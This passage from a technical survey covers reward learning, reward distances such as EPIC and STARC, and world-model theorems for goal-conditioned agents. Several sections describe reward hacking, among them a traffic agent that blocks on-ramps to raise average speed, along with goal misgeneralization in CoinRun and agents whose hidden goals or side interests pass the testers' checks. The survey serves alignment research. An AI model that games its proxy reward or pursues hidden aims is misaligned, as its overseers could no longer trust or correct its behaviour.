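Even where the tester can read w′, the result depends on the robot planning with those weights. A program that printed the human's weights but used others to choose its actions would pass. A robot can also have the right weights and plan badly. The agent that errs once in ten steps would have a regret of 0.1 in each room even if its reward were exactly the human's. Measuring its return directly would reveal the shortfall, but only in the states and environments the tester tries.

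An agent's honest explanations of its reward can help when several rewards fit the same demonstrations. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a car trained on drives in which dogs always cross the road with a person. The data fit a reward for stopping for people or dogs, but also one for stopping only when both are present. A car with the second reward may not stop for a dog on its own. Mahmud and colleagues ask the agent to report how much each feature contributes to its reward in a familiar situation, which can expose a low weight on dogs before the car meets one alone.

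For a linear reward w·φ(s), the explanation can be the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes with each feature. This gradient is w, so a single correct gradient from a human determines the intended reward. If the human can only say which of two explanations is better, Mahmud and colleagues calculate that ranking log₂(1/(1 − x)) random pairs is enough to remove a share x of the ambiguity. Four pairs would remove about 94%. These results assume that the features can express the intended reward.

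### What a missing feature can cost

Haug and colleagues use the corridor to show what happens when the features fall short. Their learner can see only whether it is in the central cell, and it imitates a teacher by matching the discounted time spent there. The following values are for γ = 0.5 and an equal chance of starting in each cell:

| Policy | Discounted time in central cell | True return |
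|---|---|---|
| Go right, alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Go left, alternate between cells 1 and 2 | 0.35 | −0.48 |
| Go to the centre, alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Go to the centre, alternate between cells 2 and 3 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

The first row shows the teacher's best policy. A learner that follows the policy in the second row matches the teacher perfectly on the only feature the learner can see, so Abbeel and Ng's bound, applied to that feature alone, would guarantee a loss of zero, but the true loss is 0.97. More demonstrations would not help, because the two policies would still look identical to the learner.

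A teacher who knows about the problem can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher follows the policy in the third row, the only other deterministic policy that matches it is the one in the fourth, so the worst outcome improves from −0.48 to −0.17.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk, ρ. They scale the true weights to length 1 and find the largest component that lies in a direction the learner cannot see. When the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the length of the missing part of the weight vector. If the learner matches the teacher to within ε in the features it has, then

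```
loss < ε/σ + ρ·D
```

where σ measures how strongly the learner's features respond to differences it can see, and D is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies. The term with ρ doesn't shrink as the imitation improves.

In the corridor, the learner sees the central cell, which has a true weight of 0. It sees none of the features that affect the reward, so ρ is at its maximum of 1. Letting the learner see cell 5 as well lowers ρ to 0.77, and adding cell 1 lowers it to 0.45. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher add whichever feature reduces the risk most at each step. This requires the teacher to already know which features matter, which the learner cannot work out from its own data.

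Abbeel and Ng give a simpler bound for a reward that is almost linear. If the part of the reward not captured by the features is never larger than e in any state, the extra loss is at most proportional to e. The same reasoning as before gives a limit of 2e/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.5 an omission of up to 0.1 per step can add at most 0.4 to the loss. The bound is useful for small omissions, but in the corridor e is 1 and the limit is 4, far more than an agent could lose there.

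These bounds apply to an agent that matches the expert's feature totals and so has no reason to push a visible feature beyond the expert's level. Optimising a reward with missing features is more dangerous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent that can shift resources from attributes the reward omits to attributes the reward includes. If the reward always increases with the included attributes and the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

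Verification can also fail in the opposite way, when the robot's reward includes a feature that the test lacks. Suppose Left again contains a button, and the robot's reward has the correct weights for the two rooms but adds 3 for each press. The robot truthfully says that it prefers staying in Right to staying in Left. But it leaves Right to press the button, and its regret is 1 in both rooms.

Abbeel and Ng point out that any reward becomes linear if every state and action has its own feature, but this would lose the advantage of few unknowns. In their 128 × 128 grid, using one feature per cell instead of one per region would multiply the number of demonstrations their formula gives by about 440.

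A more recent approach learns the features along with the policy. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) notes that, without privileged information, one generally can't ensure that the features can express the expert's reward. Its method uses features trained to distinguish many different behaviours, on the hypothesis that these will be rich enough to express that reward. The experiments support this hypothesis, but the guarantee for the true reward still depends on it.

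## If two reward functions are close, will the resulting agents behave alike?

Learning from data rarely recovers a reward exactly, so we need to know what an approximate match guarantees. In this section, R is the training reward, and the learned goal is a reward R′ that the agent optimises.

Comparing the two entry by entry can mislead in both directions, as three rewards for the two rooms show:

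| Reward | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | go to Right and stay |
| Shaped | 0 | 50 | −49 | −100 | go to Right and stay |
| Shaped, then altered | 0 | 50 | −50.1 | −100 | never stay in Right |

The shaped reward comes from potential shaping with a potential of 100 in Right. It differs from the training reward by up to 100 but ranks all policies the same way. The altered reward differs from the shaped reward in one entry, by only 1.1. But removing the shaping from the altered reward leaves a penalty of 0.1 for staying in Right, and an agent that optimises the altered reward earns no training reward.

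If no entry differs by more than e between the two reward functions, regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ), the same limit that applied to missing features. For an error of 1.1 this limit is 4.4, which is too loose to be useful in an environment where regret cannot exceed 2.

### Comparing rewards after removing the shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

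```
C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γ·R(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γ·R(S,A,S′) ]
```

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from fixed distributions. Shaping adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, and the averages subtract the same amount, so a reward and its shaped versions have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms across transitions, which ignores positive scaling:

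```
D_EPIC(R,R′) = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )
```

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent that acts optimally for R′ has

```
regret ≤ 16·K·‖R‖₂·D_EPIC(R,R′) / (1 − γ)
```

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward. K is large if the comparison gives little weight to transitions that optimal agents make, and no finite K exists if it leaves one of them out. If all eight combinations of room, action and next room count equally, K is 8 in the two rooms and the bound is 256·‖R‖₂·D_EPIC.

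Four of those eight combinations are impossible, since "stay" never changes rooms and "move" always does. EPIC includes them because they may become possible in another environment, but they can distort the comparison in the present one. For example, one could write the penalty for ending a step in Left as −1 whenever the step ends there, or as −1 for the two actions that lead there, staying in Left and moving from Right. The two versions give the same reward for every possible step, yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.71, the same as for two uncorrelated rewards. That distance is misleading for the two rooms but informative about the rewired version, where the two rewards would favor different actions.

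The distance can also be far too small. Suppose R and R′ both assign 1,000 to an impossible transition, in which the agent chooses to stay in Left but ends up in Right. On every other transition, R equals the training reward and R′ equals its negative. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.001. The regret bound still holds, but the 1,000 also inflates ‖R‖₂, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

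### A distance that bounds regret in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid these problems by using the environment's dynamics. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, all of which remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, the change that leaves each action's expected reward the same. One version picks any fixed policy π and calculates

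```
c(R)(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S′) + γ·V^π(S′) ] − V^π(s)
s(R)      = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖        (or 0 if c(R) is 0)
d(R,R′)   = ‖ s(R) − s(R′) ‖
```

where V^π is the value of π under the reward in question. The number c(R)(s,a) is the action's advantage under π. If π picks actions at random in the two rooms, the two advantages in each room are equal and opposite, so the table shows one per room:

| Learned reward | Advantage of staying in Left | Advantage of staying in Right | STARC distance from R | Largest regret |
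|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, or R with any shaping | −0.125 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| R, plus 0.4 for staying in Left | 0.125 | 0.575 | 0.41 | 0 |
| R, plus 0.5 for staying in Left | 0.188 | 0.563 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Penalty for ending a step in Left | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Negative of R | 0.125 | −0.625 | 2 | 2 |

The largest regret doesn't always rise with the distance, because STARC also takes account of how the rewards rank policies that are not optimal. Write J(π) and J′(π) for the expected returns of π under R and R′. If R′ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

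```
J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R,R′)
```

There is also a bound from below. For any two rewards, R′ ranks some π₂ at least as high as some π₁ even though

```
J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R,R′)
```

The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. The proof of the upper bound has three steps:

1. Standardising a reward only shifts and rescales the returns, so it preserves the ranking of policies. If the standardised rewards differ by at most e in any entry, each policy's standardised returns differ by at most u = e/(1 − γ).
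2. Switching from R to R′ changes the return of π₁ by at most u, R′ ranks π₂ at least as high, and switching back changes the return of π₂ by at most u. The loss is therefore at most 2u.
3. Undoing the scaling multiplies the loss by ‖c(R)‖, which is at most a constant times max J − min J.

EPIC has no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can have one in arbitrary environments, since in some of them the agent's actions don't affect its return. STARC can have a lower bound because it measures distance in a particular environment. But for the same reason, a small distance in one environment guarantees nothing in another, and one has to recompute the distance with the new dynamics.

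On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the corresponding version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimates ranked five rewards correctly, but the estimated distance between the original reward and a shaped version was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. Sampling noise always adds to the estimate, so in large environments these estimates are better for ranking rewards than for certifying that two are close.

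### Why almost any mismatch can reverse a preference

The STARC distance is zero exactly when R and R′ rank all policies the same way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies has

```
J(π₁) > J(π₂)   and   J′(π₁) < J′(π₂)
```

so that an improvement under one reward can be a loss under the other. This is true of the training reward and the version with 0.4 added for staying in Left. Starting in Left, compare an agent that stays there for ever with one that moves to Right but then leaves Right half the time, always returning from Left. The training reward gives them 0 and 0.4, while the version with the bonus gives them 0.8 and 0.4.

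Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that return is linear in the visit counts F_π(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state:

```
J(π) = Σ R(s,a)·F_π(s,a)
```

1. Take a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Small changes to it can shift its visit counts in any direction v that the dynamics allow.
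2. The shift changes the two returns by R·v and R′·v.
3. Let u and u′ be the parts of R and R′ that lie in the allowed directions, scaled to length 1. If they differ, a small shift along u − u′ raises J and lowers J′, because u·(u − u′) = 1 − u·u′ is positive and u′·(u − u′) is the negative of that.
4. The only exceptions are u = u′, when the rankings are identical, and a reward with no part in the allowed directions, which gives every policy the same return.

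Considering only policies within some ε of optimal, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because these sets also contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

With a finite set of policies, however, a reward function can rank policies differently from the true one and still be safe. For example, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean, and its owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's choices are deterministic, a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. But if the robot can randomise, this reward ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, even though the owner prefers the latter.

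For any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a different, non-constant reward that is not hackable with the original. Skalse, Howe and colleagues construct it by gradually changing the original reward towards one that reverses some preference between policies, and stopping when the first preference becomes a tie. Their result omitted the condition on visit counts, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. With only two policies, for example, the condition fails and the first tie makes the reward constant.

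The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents with the right reward and a wrong model of the dynamics, and calculates how far the model can reverse the true ranking of two policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of the next state. If one policy has the higher return under the model and the other has the higher return in reality, the two margins can't both exceed 0.83 at γ = 0.9, where the maximum return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 49.7 out of 100.

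Hackability is a strict criterion, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy is good or bad. The bonus of 0.4 makes the rewards hackable, but an agent that optimises fully still acts optimally under the training reward.

### Low error on the training data

Designers often fit a reward model to examples and check its average error on similar examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) examines when a model with low error can still lead to high regret. The two-room example shows how this can happen.

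Suppose a learned reward is exact except that it gives a reward of 5 for staying in Left, and this step makes up one in 1,000 training examples. The average error is 0.005. But an agent that optimises this reward leaves Right to collect that reward, and its regret there is 2, the largest possible. If the step made up one example in a million, the average error would be 0.000005 and the regret would still be 2. So no level of average error is low enough to guarantee low regret for every data set.

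For a fixed data set that covers everything, some level is. If each action in each state makes up at least a share p of the examples, no single entry can be wrong by more than the average error divided by p, so

```
regret ≤ 2·(average error) / ( p·(1 − γ) )
```

With p = 1/1,000 in the two rooms, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000025.

The same dependence on coverage appears in recent work on language models. One common method generates N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the reward model's mean squared error is ε² and the method picks an answer that is worse by about ε√N, up to 1. A bad answer that is generated with probability 1/N adds little to the average error, but about 63% of batches of N answers contain it. With ε = 0.01, the chosen answer can be worse by 0.1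 when N is 100 and by 1 when N is 10,000.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret using the error on the labelled data and a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large. It then chooses which answers to label to keep that factor small. Another approach is to make the agent pessimistic about rewards it is unsure of. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), this weakens the coverage requirement, but the learner needs a useful upper bound on its own error in advance.

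### Limiting how far the agent optimises

If an agent optimises an imperfect reward only partially, the damage may be smaller. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this geometrically. Training on R′ first moves the visit counts straight in the direction of R′, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the counts reach the limit of what any policy can achieve, training must turn along that boundary, and the new direction may lower the true return. The paper uses this to work out when to stop training. For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward switches between rising and falling at most once as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger.

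Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead keep the agent close to a base policy, such as typical human driving. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measuring each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, they prove

```
true improvement ≥ (1/r)·( learned improvement − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) )
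```

where χ² measures how far the agent's visit frequencies depart from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the learned reward improves by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² = 4, it may fall by 0.25. In the earlier example, where one example in 1,000 showed the agent staying in Left, an agent that always stays there has a χ² of 999.

The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² during training. The usual practice for language models penalises changes in the agent's choice of action instead, but in longer tasks small changes in action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in simulators of traffic and of insulin treatment. The table gives the true reward in thousands, where higher is better:

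| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Learned on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on action choices | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visit frequencies | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Learned on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the agent without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The results with penalties use the best penalty strength for each case, which someone without access to the true reward would have to guess. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. This protects against a wider range of errors but still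 assumes a minimum correlation.

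## What can be proved when the goal is given to the agent as an input?

So far, each agent has had one fixed goal. A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, so a tester can change the goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to suit it. In this section, the learned goal is the one the agent receives, and it matches the training objective if the agent achieves it about as reliably as any agent could.

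In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) built value estimates that take both the state and the goal as inputs. Their method learns one set of numbers to describe each state and another to describe each goal, then combines the two into a value. They showed that this lets it successfully estimate values for goals that were not in training.

A perfect training score doesn't guarantee success on new goals. Suppose an agent in the two rooms trains only on the goal "reach Right". A policy that ignores the goal it is given and always heads for Right gets a perfect score, but so does a policy that would also obey "reach Left". Testing on "reach Left" is the only way to distinguish them.

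### Obedience as a regret bound

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define competence over a stated set of goals. For every goal ψ in the set, the agent must satisfy

```
P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest achievable probability of ψ)
```

The failure rate δ is a form of regret, measured as a share of the best possible result. If the best policy would achieve a goal 90% of the time and the agent achieves it 72% of the time, δ is at least 0.2. There is no bound for goals outside the set. An agent could obey every goal in the set and head for Right whenever it received any other goal.

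Each goal is made up of sub-goals, which are conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

This criterion is looser than the discounted regret of earlier sections because "eventually" has no time limit. An agent told to reach Right eventually could wait in Left for a million steps first and still have a δ of 0.

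### Policy, goal and model

Richens and colleagues arrange three problems in a triangle. Each starts with two of the three items and looks for the third, where a model means the environment's transition probabilities:

| Known | Sought | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goals | Model | The problem their theorem addresses |

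Inverse reinforcement learning generally needs behaviour from several environments to determine the goal, and recovering a model similarly needs behaviour under several goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for one known reward contains n·log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. In the two rooms that is 2 bits, one for the choice in each room, which is far too few to specify how often a door opens.

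In an earlier theorem, which Levine summarises, the goal is fixed and the environment varies. If an agent with a known goal responds almost optimally to a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the goal. A thermostat would not meet this condition, because it would make a cold room colder if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

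The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that

- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the transition probabilities stay fixed;
- the agent can see which state it is in;
- the agent can reach every state from every other;
- the policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history;
- the failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, where n is more than 1.

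The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )
```

The theorem does not depend on how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

### How a choice of goals reveals a probability

Suppose the door out of Left opens on 90% of attempts, and a tester wants to recover this number from an optimal agent's choices.

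1. The tester gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can begin with "stay", and the door must then open at most k times in the next ten attempts. Or it can begin with "move", and the door must then open more than k times in the next ten attempts. The first action commits the agent to one of the two.
2. The agent has to return to Left after each success. It can always do so eventually, and there is no time limit, so the chance of achieving either alternative depends only on the door.
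3. The chance of at most 8 openings in ten attempts is 26%, and the chance of at most 9 is 65%. The agent therefore chooses "more than k" for every k up to 8 and switches to "at most k" at 9.
4. The tester divides the switching point by the number of attempts and gets 0.9.

The tester needs only the agent's first action for each value of k, so nobody has to try the door. The estimate came out exactly right because 90% is a whole number of tenths. An optimal agent would make the same choices for any door that opens between 84% and 93% of the time. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 90, which narrows the range to 89.4–90.4%. An agent with a δ of 0.2 might switch at 91 instead, because the two alternatives are almost equally likely at that point and the wrong choice loses little.

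Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for trying the door and one for the outcome, and the first action adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, and 100 attempts make one of depth 201. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the theorem limits the error to:

| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

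Reducing the error tenfold takes goals a hundred times as deep. Even an agent that achieves goals only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must have an accurate model, if it keeps up this rate on very deep goals. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small family of either-or goals for each transition, not every goal of a given depth.

The theorem may not cover rare events. With 25 attempts, an optimal agent bets on no openings for any door that opens less than 2.7% of the time, so it would make the same choices for a door that opens 2% of the time as for one that never opens.

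### Why goals for the next step are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, its policy does not bound any transition probability. In Left, such an agent chooses "move" when given the goal "be in Right at the next step". This shows that "move" is at least as likely as "stay" to lead to Right, but the two probabilities could be 100% and 0%, or 2% and 1%.

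The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any policy is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. The either-or goals avoid this problem because the agent chooses between two predictions about the same action, and its choice depends on how likely each one is.

### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They varied the amount of random experience used for training and trained ten agents on each amount. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities. For scale, five equally likely outcomes would each have a probability of 0.2.

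| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals stop helping beyond a depth of about 100, presumably because the remaining error comes from what the agent gets wrong. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The algorithm still worked fairly well because the agents' average failure rate was low.

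However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from their experience. The algorithm had no access to this model, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from choices alone. The experiment doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

An agent that stores values may need far fewer goals. Letcher, Richardson and Foerster, in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, a paper still in draft, run the Bellman equation in a third direction, to find the dynamics from the Q-values and a known reward. The Q-table for the two rooms shows how this works. The optimal values are 1 in Left and 2 in Right, and the actions have certain effects, so

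```
value of next room = (Q − reward) / 0.5

Left,  stay:   (0.5 − 0) / 0.5 = 1   → Left
Left,  move:   (1   − 0) / 0.5 = 2   → Right
Right, stay:   (2   − 1) / 0.5 = 2   → Right
Right, move:   (0.5 − 0) / 0.5 = 1   → Left
```

One goal is enough here because the two rooms have different values. If the values were equal, the calculation could not distinguish the rooms. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment almost any single reward function is enough, although rewards that are zero in most states may not be. When outcomes are random, recovery generally takes as many goals as there are states, unless each action has only a few possible outcomes.

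### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Two papers from 2026 remove the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that agents with randomised policies must also contain a model, as long as δ is below one half. The result needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also weaker than for deterministic agents. For a probability of 0.5 at depth 51, with δ at 0, it is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

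Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The either-or goal covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure in ten attempts, while each of Cifuentes's goals has only two alternatives, such as "the door opens 21 times in a row" and "the door fails once". If the door opens 90% of the time, these have chances of 10.9% and 10%, so an optimal agent chooses the run of 21. It would not choose a run of 22, which has a chance of 9.8%. Together, these two choices narrow the door's probability of opening to a range of about 0.3 percentage points.

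Cifuentes's theorem for randomised agents still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in. Even an agent that can't tell Left from Right needs to know how often the door in Left opens, because the goals still refer to the real rooms. After its first action, the agent can move at random, and with no time limit it will eventually make all the required attempts without knowing it. It needs knowledge only for the first choice, which depends on the probability that the door opens. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if delay were penalised.

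Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, states goals in terms of observations and assumes only a low average failure rate. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce a certain observation. A wrong bet adds little to the failure rate when the odds are close to even, but much more when there is a clear favourite. If the average failure rate is 0.05, at most 7.5% of all bets can be wrong bets on questions where one side wins at least 75% of the time.

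When the agent sees the state, repeated attempts reveal how large a probability is. When it doesn't, the attempts may start from different hidden states, and a single bet shows only which side is more likely. An optimal agent makes the same bet on a door that opens 60% of the time as on one that opens 90% of the time. Nayebi's solution is to offer a lottery as the alternative bet, much as Amin and Singh do, and to find the chance of winning at which the agent switches. With K evenly spaced chances and an average failure rate of δ̄, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most

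```
2·δ̄ + 1/(4·K²)
```

With ten lotteries, a perfect bettor's typical error is at most 0.05. If the average failure rate is 0.01, the limit rises to 0.15.

Nayebi also proves that low regret requires memory. When two histories end in the same observation but clearly favour opposite bets, an agent that treats them alike must often bet wrongly after one of them. The theorem applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so an agent can ignore all others.

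### Agents that are good at only some goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent keeps a fixed failure rate at every depth. They prove that if a deterministic agent acts only on the current state and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1, its failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete each stage is only about half as likely to complete a task with 69 stages.

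They therefore certify transitions one at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on the transition in question. For a certified transition and δ below one half, the error is at most

```
1/(2·(n + 1)·(1 − 2δ)) + δ·P·(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)
```

When P is 0.5, n is 100 and δ is 0.05, this bound is 0.019, while the bound of Richens and colleagues is 0.073. But the newer bound's second term does not shrink as n grows, so the older bound is better for very deep goals.

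In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

The certification compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can only check whether the agent knows things the tester already knows. The original theorem has the same problem, because confirming that an agent's failure rate is below δ requires knowing the highest achievable success rate, which usually depends on the same probabilities that the theorem recovers.

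Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents given their goals in language must have a partial model of the world, covering the states and actions that matter for users' requests. In tabletop robotics tasks, planning with partial models earned more reward than planning with full ones.

### The theorems assume the goal

All these results use goals the tester already knows to recover a model of the environment, and they do not uncover hidden goals. If an agent pursues something other than the goal it was given, the algorithm may return a wrong model with no sign that the mismatch caused the error.

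Suppose an agent knows that the door opens 90% of the time, but treats every request about the door opening as a request about it staying shut. Given the ten-attempt goals, it switches at k = 1, because at most one failure is likely. The tester concludes that the door opens 10% of the time. An obedient agent that wrongly believed the door opened 10% of the time would make the same choices. By measuring how often the door opens, the tester could discover that the agent's goal or its model was wrong, but not which. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the algorithm recovers those beliefs instead of the true probabilities, but this also requires the agent to pursue the goals it receives.

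Even if the agent pursues the goals it is given, the theorem concerns what it knows, not what it would do with other goals. Richens and colleagues argue that competence on a set of simple tasks can imply enough knowledge to achieve any goal in principle. An agent with that knowledge might pursue a new goal when given it, or competently pursue a different one instead. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge look-up table with the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

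Perfect performance on the tested goals also doesn't rule out other aims. If Left again contains a button, an agent could press it a thousand times between attempts at the door and still achieve every either-or goal as often as possible. The tester would recover the door's probability correctly but would not detect the agent's interest in the button.

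## Can training secure the right goal in situations it rarely or never covers?

If some situations are rare or absent in training, an agent may learn a proxy goal. This is a reward function that favours the same behaviour as the training reward in most training situations but not in some others, so training may not reveal the difference. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of such a goal in new situations, as in the first section's example of red objects and doors. In this section, "learned goal" means the reward implied by the agent's behaviour during and after training.

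Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they placed it randomly instead, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

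An agent that always runs to the right picks up many coins by accident, so its success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent may also earn little reward without pursuing a wrong goal. To distinguish the two cases, Langosco and colleagues test whether the agent's path is better explained by its heading for some goal or by its following a fixed rule without one. They count low reward as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation fits better. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and acted at random elsewhere. This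 calculation is intractable in large environments.

New situations can also narrow down which proxy the agent is pursuing. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could equally be trying to move right or to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got that far.

### Which goals fit the training behaviour?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the trained agent acts optimally in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, the set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. The training reward belongs to the set if the agent acts optimally in training.

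The two rooms provide an example if we add a third, Hall, with a one-way door to Left. An agent that starts its training in Left or Right never sees Hall. With γ = 0.5 as before:

| Reward | Best plan in Left and Right | Best plan in Hall | Training reward earned from Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | go to Right and stay | go through Left to Right | 0.5 |
| Penalty for ending a step in Left | go to Right and stay | stay in Hall | 0 |
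| Training reward, plus 10 for staying in Hall | go to Right and stay | stay in Hall | 0 |

All three rewards are training-compatible. Under the second, the agent stays in Hall because the only way out leads through Left.

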